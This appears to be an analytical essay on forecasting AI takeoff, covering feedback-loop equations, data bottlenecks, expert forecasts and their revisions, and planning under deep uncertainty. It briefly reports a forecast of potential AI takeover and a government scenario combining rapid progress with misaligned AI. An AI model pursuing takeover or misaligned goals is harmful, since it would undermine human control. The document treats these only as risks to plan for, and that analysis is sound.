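The shape of the curve also depends on what A measures. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. We can't tell from the programs themselves which description is right.

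Switching between a number and its logarithm can't create or remove an asymptote, because if one becomes infinite on some date, so does the other. Other changes of measure can, and Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. If failures happen at random, a system that averages 10 hours between them completes a one-hour task about 90 percent of the time. The success rate is 99 percent at 100 hours and 99.9 percent at 1,000 hours. If the mean time between failures goes to infinity, the success rate only reaches 100 percent.

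METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in the test, however long they were, but it might still be uncreative or slow to learn new skills. Tadepalli's model uses time horizons to infer how much research AI can do, and an infinite horizon there would give the finite result that AI could do all of it.

Forecasts of the time between two named levels of ability avoid part of this problem. The date on which AI can replace a company's coding staff does not depend on the scale we use to describe its ability. Forecasts that extend a curve in effective compute are more exposed to the problem, because even unlimited effective compute may not produce skills that companies have no good way to grade.

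### Progress in only some abilities

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their equations by separating narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. The feedback loop depends only on narrow capability, so AI could improve at AI research at an accelerating rate while its usefulness elsewhere grew slowly.

Call the percentage by which broad capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent the pass-through. Broad capability accelerates only if

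elasticity of dA/dt to A + elasticity of the pass-through to A > 1

For example, suppose the first term is 1.1, so that each doubling of efficiency makes efficiency grow 7 percent faster. If each doubling also cuts the pass-through by 10 percent, the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 3.5 percent each time, so progress in most other fields slows down even as software progress speeds up.

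*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. Models learn what they can practice, and for most jobs the training data describes the work without recording how people do it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. Reed thinks much of the missing data, such as how customers react to a new product, won't exist until companies use AI in the real economy, so researchers can't simulate it in a data center.

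Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that automated researchers could invent a method that learns from as little data as people need. A trained model often fails on tasks outside its training, but learning methods carry over well. For example, the method behind AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go. With such a method, AI companies could collect the data for other jobs within months. Reed doubts that researchers could recognize such a method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that the researchers would have some real tasks available.

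This disagreement matters most for forecasts that end with AI surpassing people in every field. Patel expects that to happen soon after AI research is automated, although Reed had cited Patel's earlier view that an intelligence explosion would require wide deployment. The disagreement matters much less for Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which measures progress in software. Neither Reed nor Forethought has a measurement of how well a learning method developed on computer tasks would work elsewhere.

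### Growth spurts

To show how a growth spurt stalls when AI helps with only some of the work, Cunningham and colleagues use a model that needs two processes, whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Here A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI improves only the second. Suppose the second process uses 90 percent of the compute at first.

| Improvement in the second process | Overall gain | Overall gain from another 1 percent improvement |
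|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90% |
| 10-fold | 5.3-fold | 0.47% |
| 100-fold | 9.2-fold | 0.08% |
| 1,000-fold | 9.9-fold | 0.01% |

The early gains are almost as large as they would be if AI were improving everything. But the overall gain can't exceed tenfold, because the first process, which AI isn't improving, still uses its original amount of compute. The acceleration stalls unless AI learns to improve that process too.

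Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results take few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. If they are right, measurements taken early in the automation of research will tend to overstate how long the acceleration can last.

### Limits from data

A shortage of data could also change the model's equation. Forethought considers three kinds of shortage: too few examples of a familiar kind, examples that aren't good enough, and no examples at all of a new skill. Having too few familiar examples shouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion, because better algorithms get the same result from less data, but the other two shortages are more serious.

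Companies now improve their training data largely by drawing on human knowledge, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself, which takes more thought and more compute. AI also understands current methods partly because people have written so much about them. When it invents a new method, it won't have that material to learn from, and a few AI-written papers would not replace millions of tutorials and programs. Forethought calls this second problem a "paradigm tax".

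Forethought argues that these obstacles would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same proportion. This holds mathematically if the proportion is constant. In the worked example with r = 1.2, making every doubling take 50 percent longer lengthens ten doublings from 30 months to 45, but each doubling is still 7 percent shorter than the one before.

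The conclusion can change if the handicap grows. In that example, an increase of just over 7 percent with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. Forethought offers good reasons to think that AI can produce data above the human level, but much less evidence that the difficulty would stay constant as AI moved further beyond that level.

The past may also be a poor guide because researchers respond to the resources they have. Forethought thinks that fixing training compute could halve r, because some algorithms work better in larger training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many of these algorithms because they expected training runs to grow. With compute fixed, they might look for different algorithms, and past data can't show how many they would find.

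### How far ahead the equations agree

Forecasters can predict the next part of a curve without knowing how it ends. Ord accepts that a model can be useful over a limited range even if it eventually gives an impossible result.

We can test this with three equations that all start with a first doubling of four months and an elasticity of 1.1, as in the example with r = 1.2. In the first, the growth rate of A rises by 7 percent with each doubling of A. In the second, which behaves like A · log A, the growth rate rises by the same absolute amount with each doubling. The third follows the first until the growth rate has doubled. After that the growth rate stays constant, as it might if there were a minimum generation time.

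| Equation | 1,000-fold gain | 10-billion-fold gain | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30 months | 54 months | Infinite |
| A · log A | 31 months | 71 months | 33 million-fold |
| Power law with a limit on the growth rate | 30 months | 78 months | 25 million-fold |

On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a 1,000-fold gain equals three years of earlier progress and a 10-billion-fold gain equals ten. At the three-year mark, the three equations are within about 5 percent of each other, while their range for the initial speed-up spans a factor of 16, so the choice of equation hardly matters for that part of the forecast. At the ten-year mark, the slowest equation takes 45 percent longer than the fastest, and at five years the difference is infinite.

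The equations' predictions diverge sooner when feedback is stronger. With r = 2 and the same first doubling time, a 1,000-fold gain takes 13 months under the power law and 20 months under the alternative.

Ord's argument about asymptotes therefore shows that we can't confidently forecast the long run, or claim that an r above 1 today guarantees a runaway. It gives little reason to doubt Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year. Growth spurts and slow retraining give more reason to doubt that estimate, because they can take effect early. In the two-process example, progress hits its ceiling after little more than three doublings, but three years of progress would take ten doublings.

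A forecaster can still include such possibilities in a probability. Suppose the 60 percent is right if Davidson and Houlden's equations hold, and there is a 30 percent chance of a spurt that ends before AI has made three years of progress. The probability then falls to 42 percent. It would be 54 percent with a 10 percent chance of such a spurt, and 24 percent with a 60 percent chance. No existing data show which of these chances is right.

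## Using expert forecasts and checking their record

When no data show how likely a growth spurt is, a forecaster has to estimate the probability by judgment. A person can allow for things a model leaves out, including the possibility that the model is wrong. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave a median date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland settled on 2030 because the model might contain unknown mistakes. By late 2025 this looked wise, since Lifland's group had found mistakes and its next model gave later dates. In November 2026, however, the group forecast that AI would replace human AI researchers altogether in 2027. If that is right, even December 2028 was too late, and Lifland's adjustment made the forecast worse.

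Expert judgment adds less information when forecasters have all read the same models and reports. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, took the parallelization penalty for one estimate from Davidson's takeoff model. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the essay forecasting superintelligence by 2030. Both Patel and the AI Futures Project cite METR's assessment of Anthropic as important evidence.

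Suppose ten forecasters make errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their ten forecasts reduces the error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts would, because 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2. Nobody has measured this correlation for takeoff forecasters, but it is probably high.

### A pilot study with 18 forecasters

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. They forecast whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times as fast.

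The experts gave this a median chance of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. Both groups thought improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to speed up, and neither expected physical compute to grow much faster.

METR also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' median hardly moved, at 20.5 percent. A single person who held both of the superforecasters' medians could give AI at most a 44 percent chance of passing that test, because 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The experts either already expected AI to pass or thought that passing would make little difference. Neither group would have learned much from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

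The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold acceleration. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

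### Comparing the pilot with 2026

METR later found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before. That figure is below the pilot's threshold, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies use different baselines. The assessment of Anthropic compares recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been improving faster than in the pilot's baseline years.

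The pace of Epoch AI's capability index nearly doubled in April 2024. If the earlier pace represents 2018 to 2024, Anthropic's recent pace is roughly 3.5 times the baseline, which would be fast enough if it lasted two years. METR's lower estimate, which includes other developers' models, gives about 2.6 times the baseline. If effective compute grew at the same rate before and after 2024, the multiple is about 2.

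The forecast is still unresolved because the last period that could qualify covers 2027 and 2028, and the acceleration at Anthropic has lasted only about a year. If that year ran at twice the baseline pace, the next would have to run at four times the baseline for the two years to average three times.

The answer may be disputed even in 2029. The pilot defines effective compute by how much more compute the developers of an earlier model would have needed to match a later one, using the algorithms of their own time and with about three months to adapt them. A theoretical panel of experts, which nobody has convened, would decide when two models were equally good by judging their economic value.

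### Individual forecasts and the events they refer to

The best-known individual forecasts are about different events. Greenblatt's is about whether a software-only explosion is feasible, meaning one that would raise effective compute to more than 500 times its trend level. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecasts AI that can build its own successor. Anthropic defines this as a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it isn't inevitable.

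Lifland and colleagues forecast an AI that can take over AI research and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, considers an AI that can take over AI research slightly less likely than they do.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | A software-only explosion is feasible | None | About 50% |
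| Clark | AI can build its own successor | End of 2028 | 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | AI can take over AI research | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | 2030 | None given |

Only Greenblatt's forecast is directly about takeoff. The others predict only dates, which don't show how fast takeoff would be, because a company could build an AI that designs its own successor without getting that successor any sooner.

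The calculation behind Greenblatt's 50 percent contained a mistake. A reader corrected it and got a return to labor of about 0.9, just below the threshold of 1 for a software-only explosion. Greenblatt accepted the correction but also came to think that a gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about twice as many doublings of AI labor as the calculation had assumed, which raises the return to 1.8. The post still gives roughly 50 percent. That forecast is defensible when one correction can double the estimated return, but readers can learn little from it except that Greenblatt doesn't know.

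Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away, but changed position within a few months. Patel cites METR's assessment, data from AI companies and AI's sudden progress in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, so Patel thinks an AI good at well-defined problems will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of slow takeoff based on world output, now predicts very rapid progress with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz.

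The wording of a question can change the answer as much as new evidence does. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. Estimates of AI's current usefulness also depend on the question. In Anthropic's informal polls, staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's question leaves out any speed-up GPT-5.2 had already provided.

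### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, so readers can check how stable they are. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) depicted a takeoff during 2027, the year they considered most likely, though their median dates were somewhat later. The group changed its forecasts after building a new model, then partly reversed that change in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

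| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The new model puts full coding automation about 3 to 5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027; in August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance before 2029 |

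Mistakes in the old model caused much of the first revision. The model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated the speedup from partly automated research. Correcting the treatment of partial automation added about two years to Lifland's median, and including experimental compute added about one more. The group said such changes had affected its views more than new evidence had.

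The takeoff forecast also changed. The December model had a slower median takeoff than its predecessor, and it gave a 38 percent chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. In August the group accounted for the time needed to train new models, which lowered the estimated chance of very fast takeoffs.

The November update mainly forecasts dates, but those dates imply a fast takeoff. If AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses top experts at virtually everything before 2028, less than a year separates the two milestones. We can't compare this directly with Lifland's earlier estimate of a 30 percent chance of takeoff in under a year, because that estimate covered the longer interval from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

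### Healthy updating or weak credences?

Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, so a revision isn't a fault in itself. These revisions also look larger than they were if you compare only the medians. In December 2025, Lifland's 80 percent interval for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so moving the median by a year and a half was a small change relative to that range.

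Consistent forecasters can't predict which way their next revision will go, because they would already have made any change they expected. Kokotajlo broke this rule in December 2025, when he mentioned private information and said he expected his next update to be toward shorter timelines, as it turned out to be.

Consistent forecasters should also change their probabilities only so much. If they start at probability p, the squares of all their later changes should add up to p(1−p), on average, by the time the outcome is known. Someone who starts at 20 percent should expect a total of 0.16. Going from 20 to 60 percent, back to 25 and up to 60 again already gives 0.41. This could happen once by bad luck, but a forecaster who did it on many questions would be overreacting to evidence. We can't apply the test properly to the AI Futures Project without a series of its probabilities for one fixed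 event, and its headline milestone has changed.

The November revision reveals a more serious problem. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's findings that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. The estimate may be too high, but if it is right, the model's ranges were too narrow or its equations were wrong. When they kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027, so that date rests on outcomes that were very unlikely under the model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later again. Their final forecasts also draw on several simpler extrapolations.

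Tadepalli, who largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, thinks people are now revising their views too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research, so its findings don't show whether an automated researcher would soon lead to superintelligence. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic increased its experimental compute faster than before, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If it did, less of the acceleration would be due to AI.

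Mowshowitz thinks many of these forecasters are making updates they should have made months ago. Tadepalli and Mowshowitz disagree about where forecasts should end up, but both think people have reacted too strongly to one report.

The evidence partly fits both explanations. The forecasts respond to new information, but a single report and the discovery of a few modeling errors have each moved them by a year or more. A reader who needs a forecast for several years ahead should therefore allow some extra uncertainty for future revisions. Takeoff forecasts deserve even more caution. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year and thought disputes over how to model it mattered more.

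### Do formal models lend authority to guesses?

Some critics say the models look more rigorous than they are. One LessWrong commenter pointed to the guess in Davidson and Houlden's paper that fundamental improvements could make learning algorithms 3 to 30 times as efficient as the brain's. The commenter said known physical limits barely constrain this number and asked why it couldn't be 300 or 3 million. Another commenter argued that a complicated calculation with such uncertain inputs can be worse than an openly intuitive guess.

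Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is about estimating the inputs. Writing out the equations lets other people change the assumptions, and by running the simulation Davidson learned what the best guesses for the inputs implied. But he agreed that the range for software's limits should be much wider, with more probability on extreme explosions. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of its aim and promised more qualifications. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

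Davidson is right that explicit equations are useful. Without them, nobody could have checked that the 60 percent chance of three years of progress in one mostly reflects a guess about the initial speed-up. But the objection to treating the results as authoritative still holds, because running five researchers' guesses through thousands of simulations doesn't make them better evidence. The same applies to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which has carried a disclaimer since December 2025 that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Its authors consider this unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

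### Testing calibration when the event happens at most once

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. A single takeoff can't show whether they are. The experts gave the pilot's threefold acceleration 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did (0.20/0.08), and the superforecasters gave 1.15 times the experts' probability to its not happening (0.92/0.80). Someone who began by trusting the two groups' forecasts equally should put 71 percent of their trust in the experts if the acceleration happens and 47 percent if it doesn't. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favor of one group would typically take about 40 to 55 independent questions with the same two forecasts.

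One alternative is to check how the same people did on other questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
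|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

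This record is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 8 percent somewhat, but not to adopt the fastest forecasts, because most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Predicting a benchmark score also takes different knowledge from predicting whether AI research will accelerate itself.

Forecasters can also make intermediate predictions that come due before the main event. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for making a forecast but calls the lack of such predictions unfortunate. *AI 2027* did include them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. The original figure would also have been 75 percent if they had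 averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By November, their group's estimate of AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

A forecast's grade also depends on which tasks count. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times those that AI manages in real work at OpenAI and Google, at an 80 percent success rate. But AI has done better than expected on software tasks that are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its own earlier prediction was too low. It had predicted that AI could handle such tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests, and the true figure was around 20 times. Forecasters therefore need to choose the tasks and the scoring method before they see the results.

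For takeoff, the most useful intermediate predictions would be about the acceleration itself. A forecaster could publish a probability distribution each quarter for how much AI will be speeding up research six months later, and outside evaluators could measure the actual speedup. Before research is fully automated, this would expose errors like the one in the AI Futures Project's August forecast. But it couldn't show how long the acceleration would last afterward. The group's forecasts also now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, so a substantial deliberate slowdown would leave them untested.

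## Choosing between a probability, a range and a set of scenarios

Governments and AI companies have to plan for takeoff even though the forecasts keep changing. They can ask forecasters for a single probability, a range, or a set of scenarios without probabilities. The best choice depends on the kind of uncertainty takeoff involves and the decision they have to make.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker knows from experience roughly what share of the bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a bigger factory has no such record, because the situation is too unusual to group with others. The manufacturer can only make an estimate and judge how far to trust it.

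Forecasters have no earlier takeoffs to count. But they can measure trends in some of the inputs to a takeoff forecast, because companies release models and buy chips often enough.

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues offered a finer scale in *Defining Uncertainty* (2003), written for people who use models to advise on policy. They place three levels between complete certainty and total ignorance:

- Statistical uncertainty: people can describe what they don't know with probabilities or margins of error.
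- Scenario uncertainty: people can list what might happen but don't understand the mechanisms well enough to give probabilities.
- Recognized ignorance: people know that they don't understand the basic relationships, so even their scenarios have a weak basis.

A later version by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010) adds a level at which people can rank outcomes by likelihood without putting numbers on them. The 2003 paper also classifies uncertainty by where it lies in a model, so one forecast can involve several levels.

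The term "deep uncertainty" comes from work on long-term policy at the research organization RAND. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) applies it when analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities for its main inputs, or the value of the possible outcomes. Disagreement is enough, even if each person is confident. Takeoff meets this definition because forecasters disagree about whether scarce compute would stall AI research and whether to model compute as fixed.

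### Can forecasters always give a number?

Many statisticians and philosophers reject Knight's distinction. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, or credence, so anyone can give one for an event that happens only once. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that we can infer credences from the bets people would accept. Someone who would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if takeoff is fast has a credence of 0.3. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that people whose choices meet certain rules of consistency act as if they had exact probabilities. On this view, a government gains nothing by refusing to state a probability, because its choices will imply one anyway.

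Bayesians can also handle disagreement about equations by giving each one a probability. For example, a 30 percent chance of an early growth spurt lowers Davidson and Houlden's estimate from 60 percent to 42 percent.

A decision usually reveals much less than an exact credence, although Bayesians are right that forecasters can always produce a number. A government that refuses to pay 10 to halve a loss of 100 acts as if the chance of that loss were below 20 percent, but the refusal doesn't show whether its credence is 1 percent or 19. The 42 percent figure also depends on a guess about growth spurts, and other plausible guesses give figures from 24 to 54 percent.

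A forecaster who finds all those values reasonable can report the whole range. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability and represent it as a set of probabilities. Its main advantage is showing how much evidence supports a belief. Someone who has watched a coin land thousands of times and someone who knows almost nothing about takeoff might both say 50 percent, but only the first has a good reason to prefer 50 to 40.

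Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat known and unknown odds differently. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think black is less likely than red. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for black fits both choices. Bayesians see this as a mistake, while supporters of imprecise probability think it can be reasonable to prefer known odds.

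One problem with a range is that it doesn't determine what to do. The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) considers two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But someone whose range for the event is 10 to 80 percent, and who judges each bet by the worst probability in that range, would refuse both. Anyone with a single probability for the event would accept at least one.

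New evidence may not narrow a forecaster's range. Suppose the range for a fast takeoff is 10 to 60 percent, and a study finds something that is three times as likely if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. Updating both ends gives 25 to 82 percent, which is higher but also slightly wider. The ends of the range are also judgments, and a forecaster who can't defend 42 percent over 40 may not be able to defend a lower limit of 10 percent over 8.

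### Which parts of takeoff have which uncertainty

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) goes through the feedback loop step by step and asks how much METR's assessment of Anthropic should change our view of each step.

The biggest change concerns how much research labor a company gains when its models improve. Research labor at Anthropic seems to have grown quickly while its models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index. Davidson would have expected that much extra labor to require a much larger gain in capability.

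The evidence is much less informative about whether extra labor produces more research when compute is scarce. Progress roughly doubled although training compute didn't grow faster, which counts against the most extreme view, that more labor barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't test the view Davidson finds more plausible, that scarce compute would limit the speed-up only once progress reached several times today's pace.

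Davidson slightly raised their own estimate for the last step, from research effort to better models, and argues that people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should raise theirs more, because something must explain the faster progress. The exception is if hiring or growth in experimental compute also sped up, as Tadepalli suspects. Davidson concludes that the evidence favors accelerating progress but that "it could still go either way".

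The next table sorts the parts of a takeoff forecast by the evidence available.

| Part of the forecast | Evidence | What forecasters can defend |
|---|---|---|
| Recent pace at Anthropic | A benchmark index and internal data | A range: about twice the earlier pace, though 1.3 or 3 times is possible |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Several data sets, with disputed methods | A range: 2- to 50-fold a year |
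| Returns to research, r | A widely used formula, with disputed growth rates | A range: 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Initial speed-up after automation | A survey of five researchers and a simple formula | A range set by judgment: 2 to 32 times |
| Whether labor can replace compute | Two estimates of σ that contradict each other | Separate cases, with and without a low ceiling |
| Progress far beyond human ability | No direct data and no agreed equation | Scenarios |

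None of these uncertainties is purely statistical. Even for the recent pace, METR allows for more uncertainty than the margin of error in its main analysis. In the first four rows, though, forecasters mostly disagree about numbers, and better data could narrow their disagreement. In the last two, they disagree about how the process works, so an average of their numbers may not describe a possible outcome.

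The kind of uncertainty also depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. Different growth equations can give nearly the same results for the first few years and diverge later, so a probability for those years is easier to defend than one for the long run, as long as the forecaster allows for the chance that progress stalls early.

### What each form of forecast leaves out

| Form | Example | What readers learn | What they can't tell |
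|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | Greenblatt: about 50% that a software-only explosion is feasible | How heavily to weigh the event in a decision | Which assumptions matter, and how easily the number could change |
| Range for an outcome | Davidson in 2023: an 80% chance that takeoff lasts between 0.3 and 20 years | How wide the spread is | Whether the spread comes from different inputs or different equations |
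| Probability under stated assumptions | Tadepalli: an explosion in 49% of draws | What the assumptions imply | How likely the assumptions are |
| Scenarios without probabilities | The UK government's "Take-Off" | What a plan might have to cope with | How likely each scenario is, and what the set leaves out |

A single figure can be particularly misleading when the answer depends on one disputed assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste into two skills. One is finding small experiments whose results carry over to large training runs. The other is telling whether a better test score means a model is more useful in practice. ronbodkin expects AI to learn the second skill more slowly because success is hard to measure.

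If AI improves one-sixth as fast at the second skill as at the first, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything in February 2029. If it improves equally fast at both, the date is June 2027. The average of the two dates is April 2028, which neither version predicts. A reader would learn more from both dates and the assumption behind each.

In November, Lifland and colleagues published a separate result for each of their methods, with dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher running from February 2027 to mid-2028. This range shows how much the choice of method matters. However, several of the methods rely on the same recent data from Anthropic, so those methods could all be wrong in the same direction.

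People can easily lose track of conditions when they combine such results. One of the methods is a simple model by Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity. Lifland and colleagues infer that a Superhuman AI Researcher would then arrive in 2027. That date depends on the same condition, which Davidson doesn't treat as settled.

Some conclusions hold under quite different assumptions, so forecasters can state them without an exact probability. In most runs of Kwa's simpler model for METR, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Kwa therefore suspects that existing trends will produce extremely powerful AI even without the superhuman research taste behind the AI Futures Project's fastest forecasts.

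### Two sets of scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures to help officials test their policies. In two of them, AI progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In another two, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the fifth, called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

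The office left likelihoods out of the project. It argues that scenarios suit deep uncertainty, which it says people can't resolve by collecting data or calculating probabilities. This is only partly true of takeoff, because companies could publish data on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the input that matters most in Tadepalli's model.

One scenario in five is about takeoff, but that doesn't mean takeoff has a 20 percent chance. When the office built its first set in 2023, it combined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts then chose five of the remaining 13 for being diverse and informative rather than for being the most likely. The document does include judgments of likelihood elsewhere, such as the finding that AI systems will likely operate even more autonomously by 2030.

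Take-Off also combines rapid progress with misaligned AI, weak international cooperation and a race in which developers neglect safety. If a policy fails in that scenario, officials can't tell whether the speed of progress or the poor security caused the failure. A second takeoff scenario with good security would help separate the two causes. Take-Off describes the world in 2030 without specifying how many months the final acceleration took. Officials planning an emergency response would need to know that.

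Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, connect their scenarios to an explicit model. The user chooses how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. The model then calculates US GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios.

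| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 compared with a world without AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

When the median answers from a survey of 10,980 US adults are put into the model, the results are close to the substantial scenario. This shows what the public's expectations would mean for the economy, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is likely.

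Growth could exceed the "Extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows 15 percent a year. Very little of that growth comes from faster research. The model leaves out important feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce an explosion driven by AI research. Korinek also worked with Davidson on the network model in which growth reached a singularity within six years. The two papers make different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other, but a reader who took the three scenarios for the full range of outcomes would overlook the possibility of takeoff.

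The scenarios also differ little before 2028. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on employment so far are consistent with both modest change and the early stages of much more extreme change. A government that waited for economic data to show which scenario it was in would have little time to respond.

### When the exact probability matters

Suppose a fast takeoff would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution would halve it. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the precaution saves 50p on average. It is worth buying at a cost of c when

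50p > c, or p > c/50

I would use a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for p. The upper end is Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the probability of three years of progress in one year. The lower end allows for the possibility that the equations are wrong, for example about growth spurts.

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability | Average net gain at p = 0.1 | Average net gain at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
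| 2 | 0.04 | 3 | 28 |
| 10 | 0.2 | −5 | 20 |
| 35 | 0.7 | −30 | −5 |

If the precaution costs 2, it is worth taking at every probability in the range, and if it costs 35, it is never worth taking. People who disagree about whether p is 0.1 or 0.6 should therefore make the same choice in both cases. Their disagreement affects the choice only when the cost is between 5 and 30.

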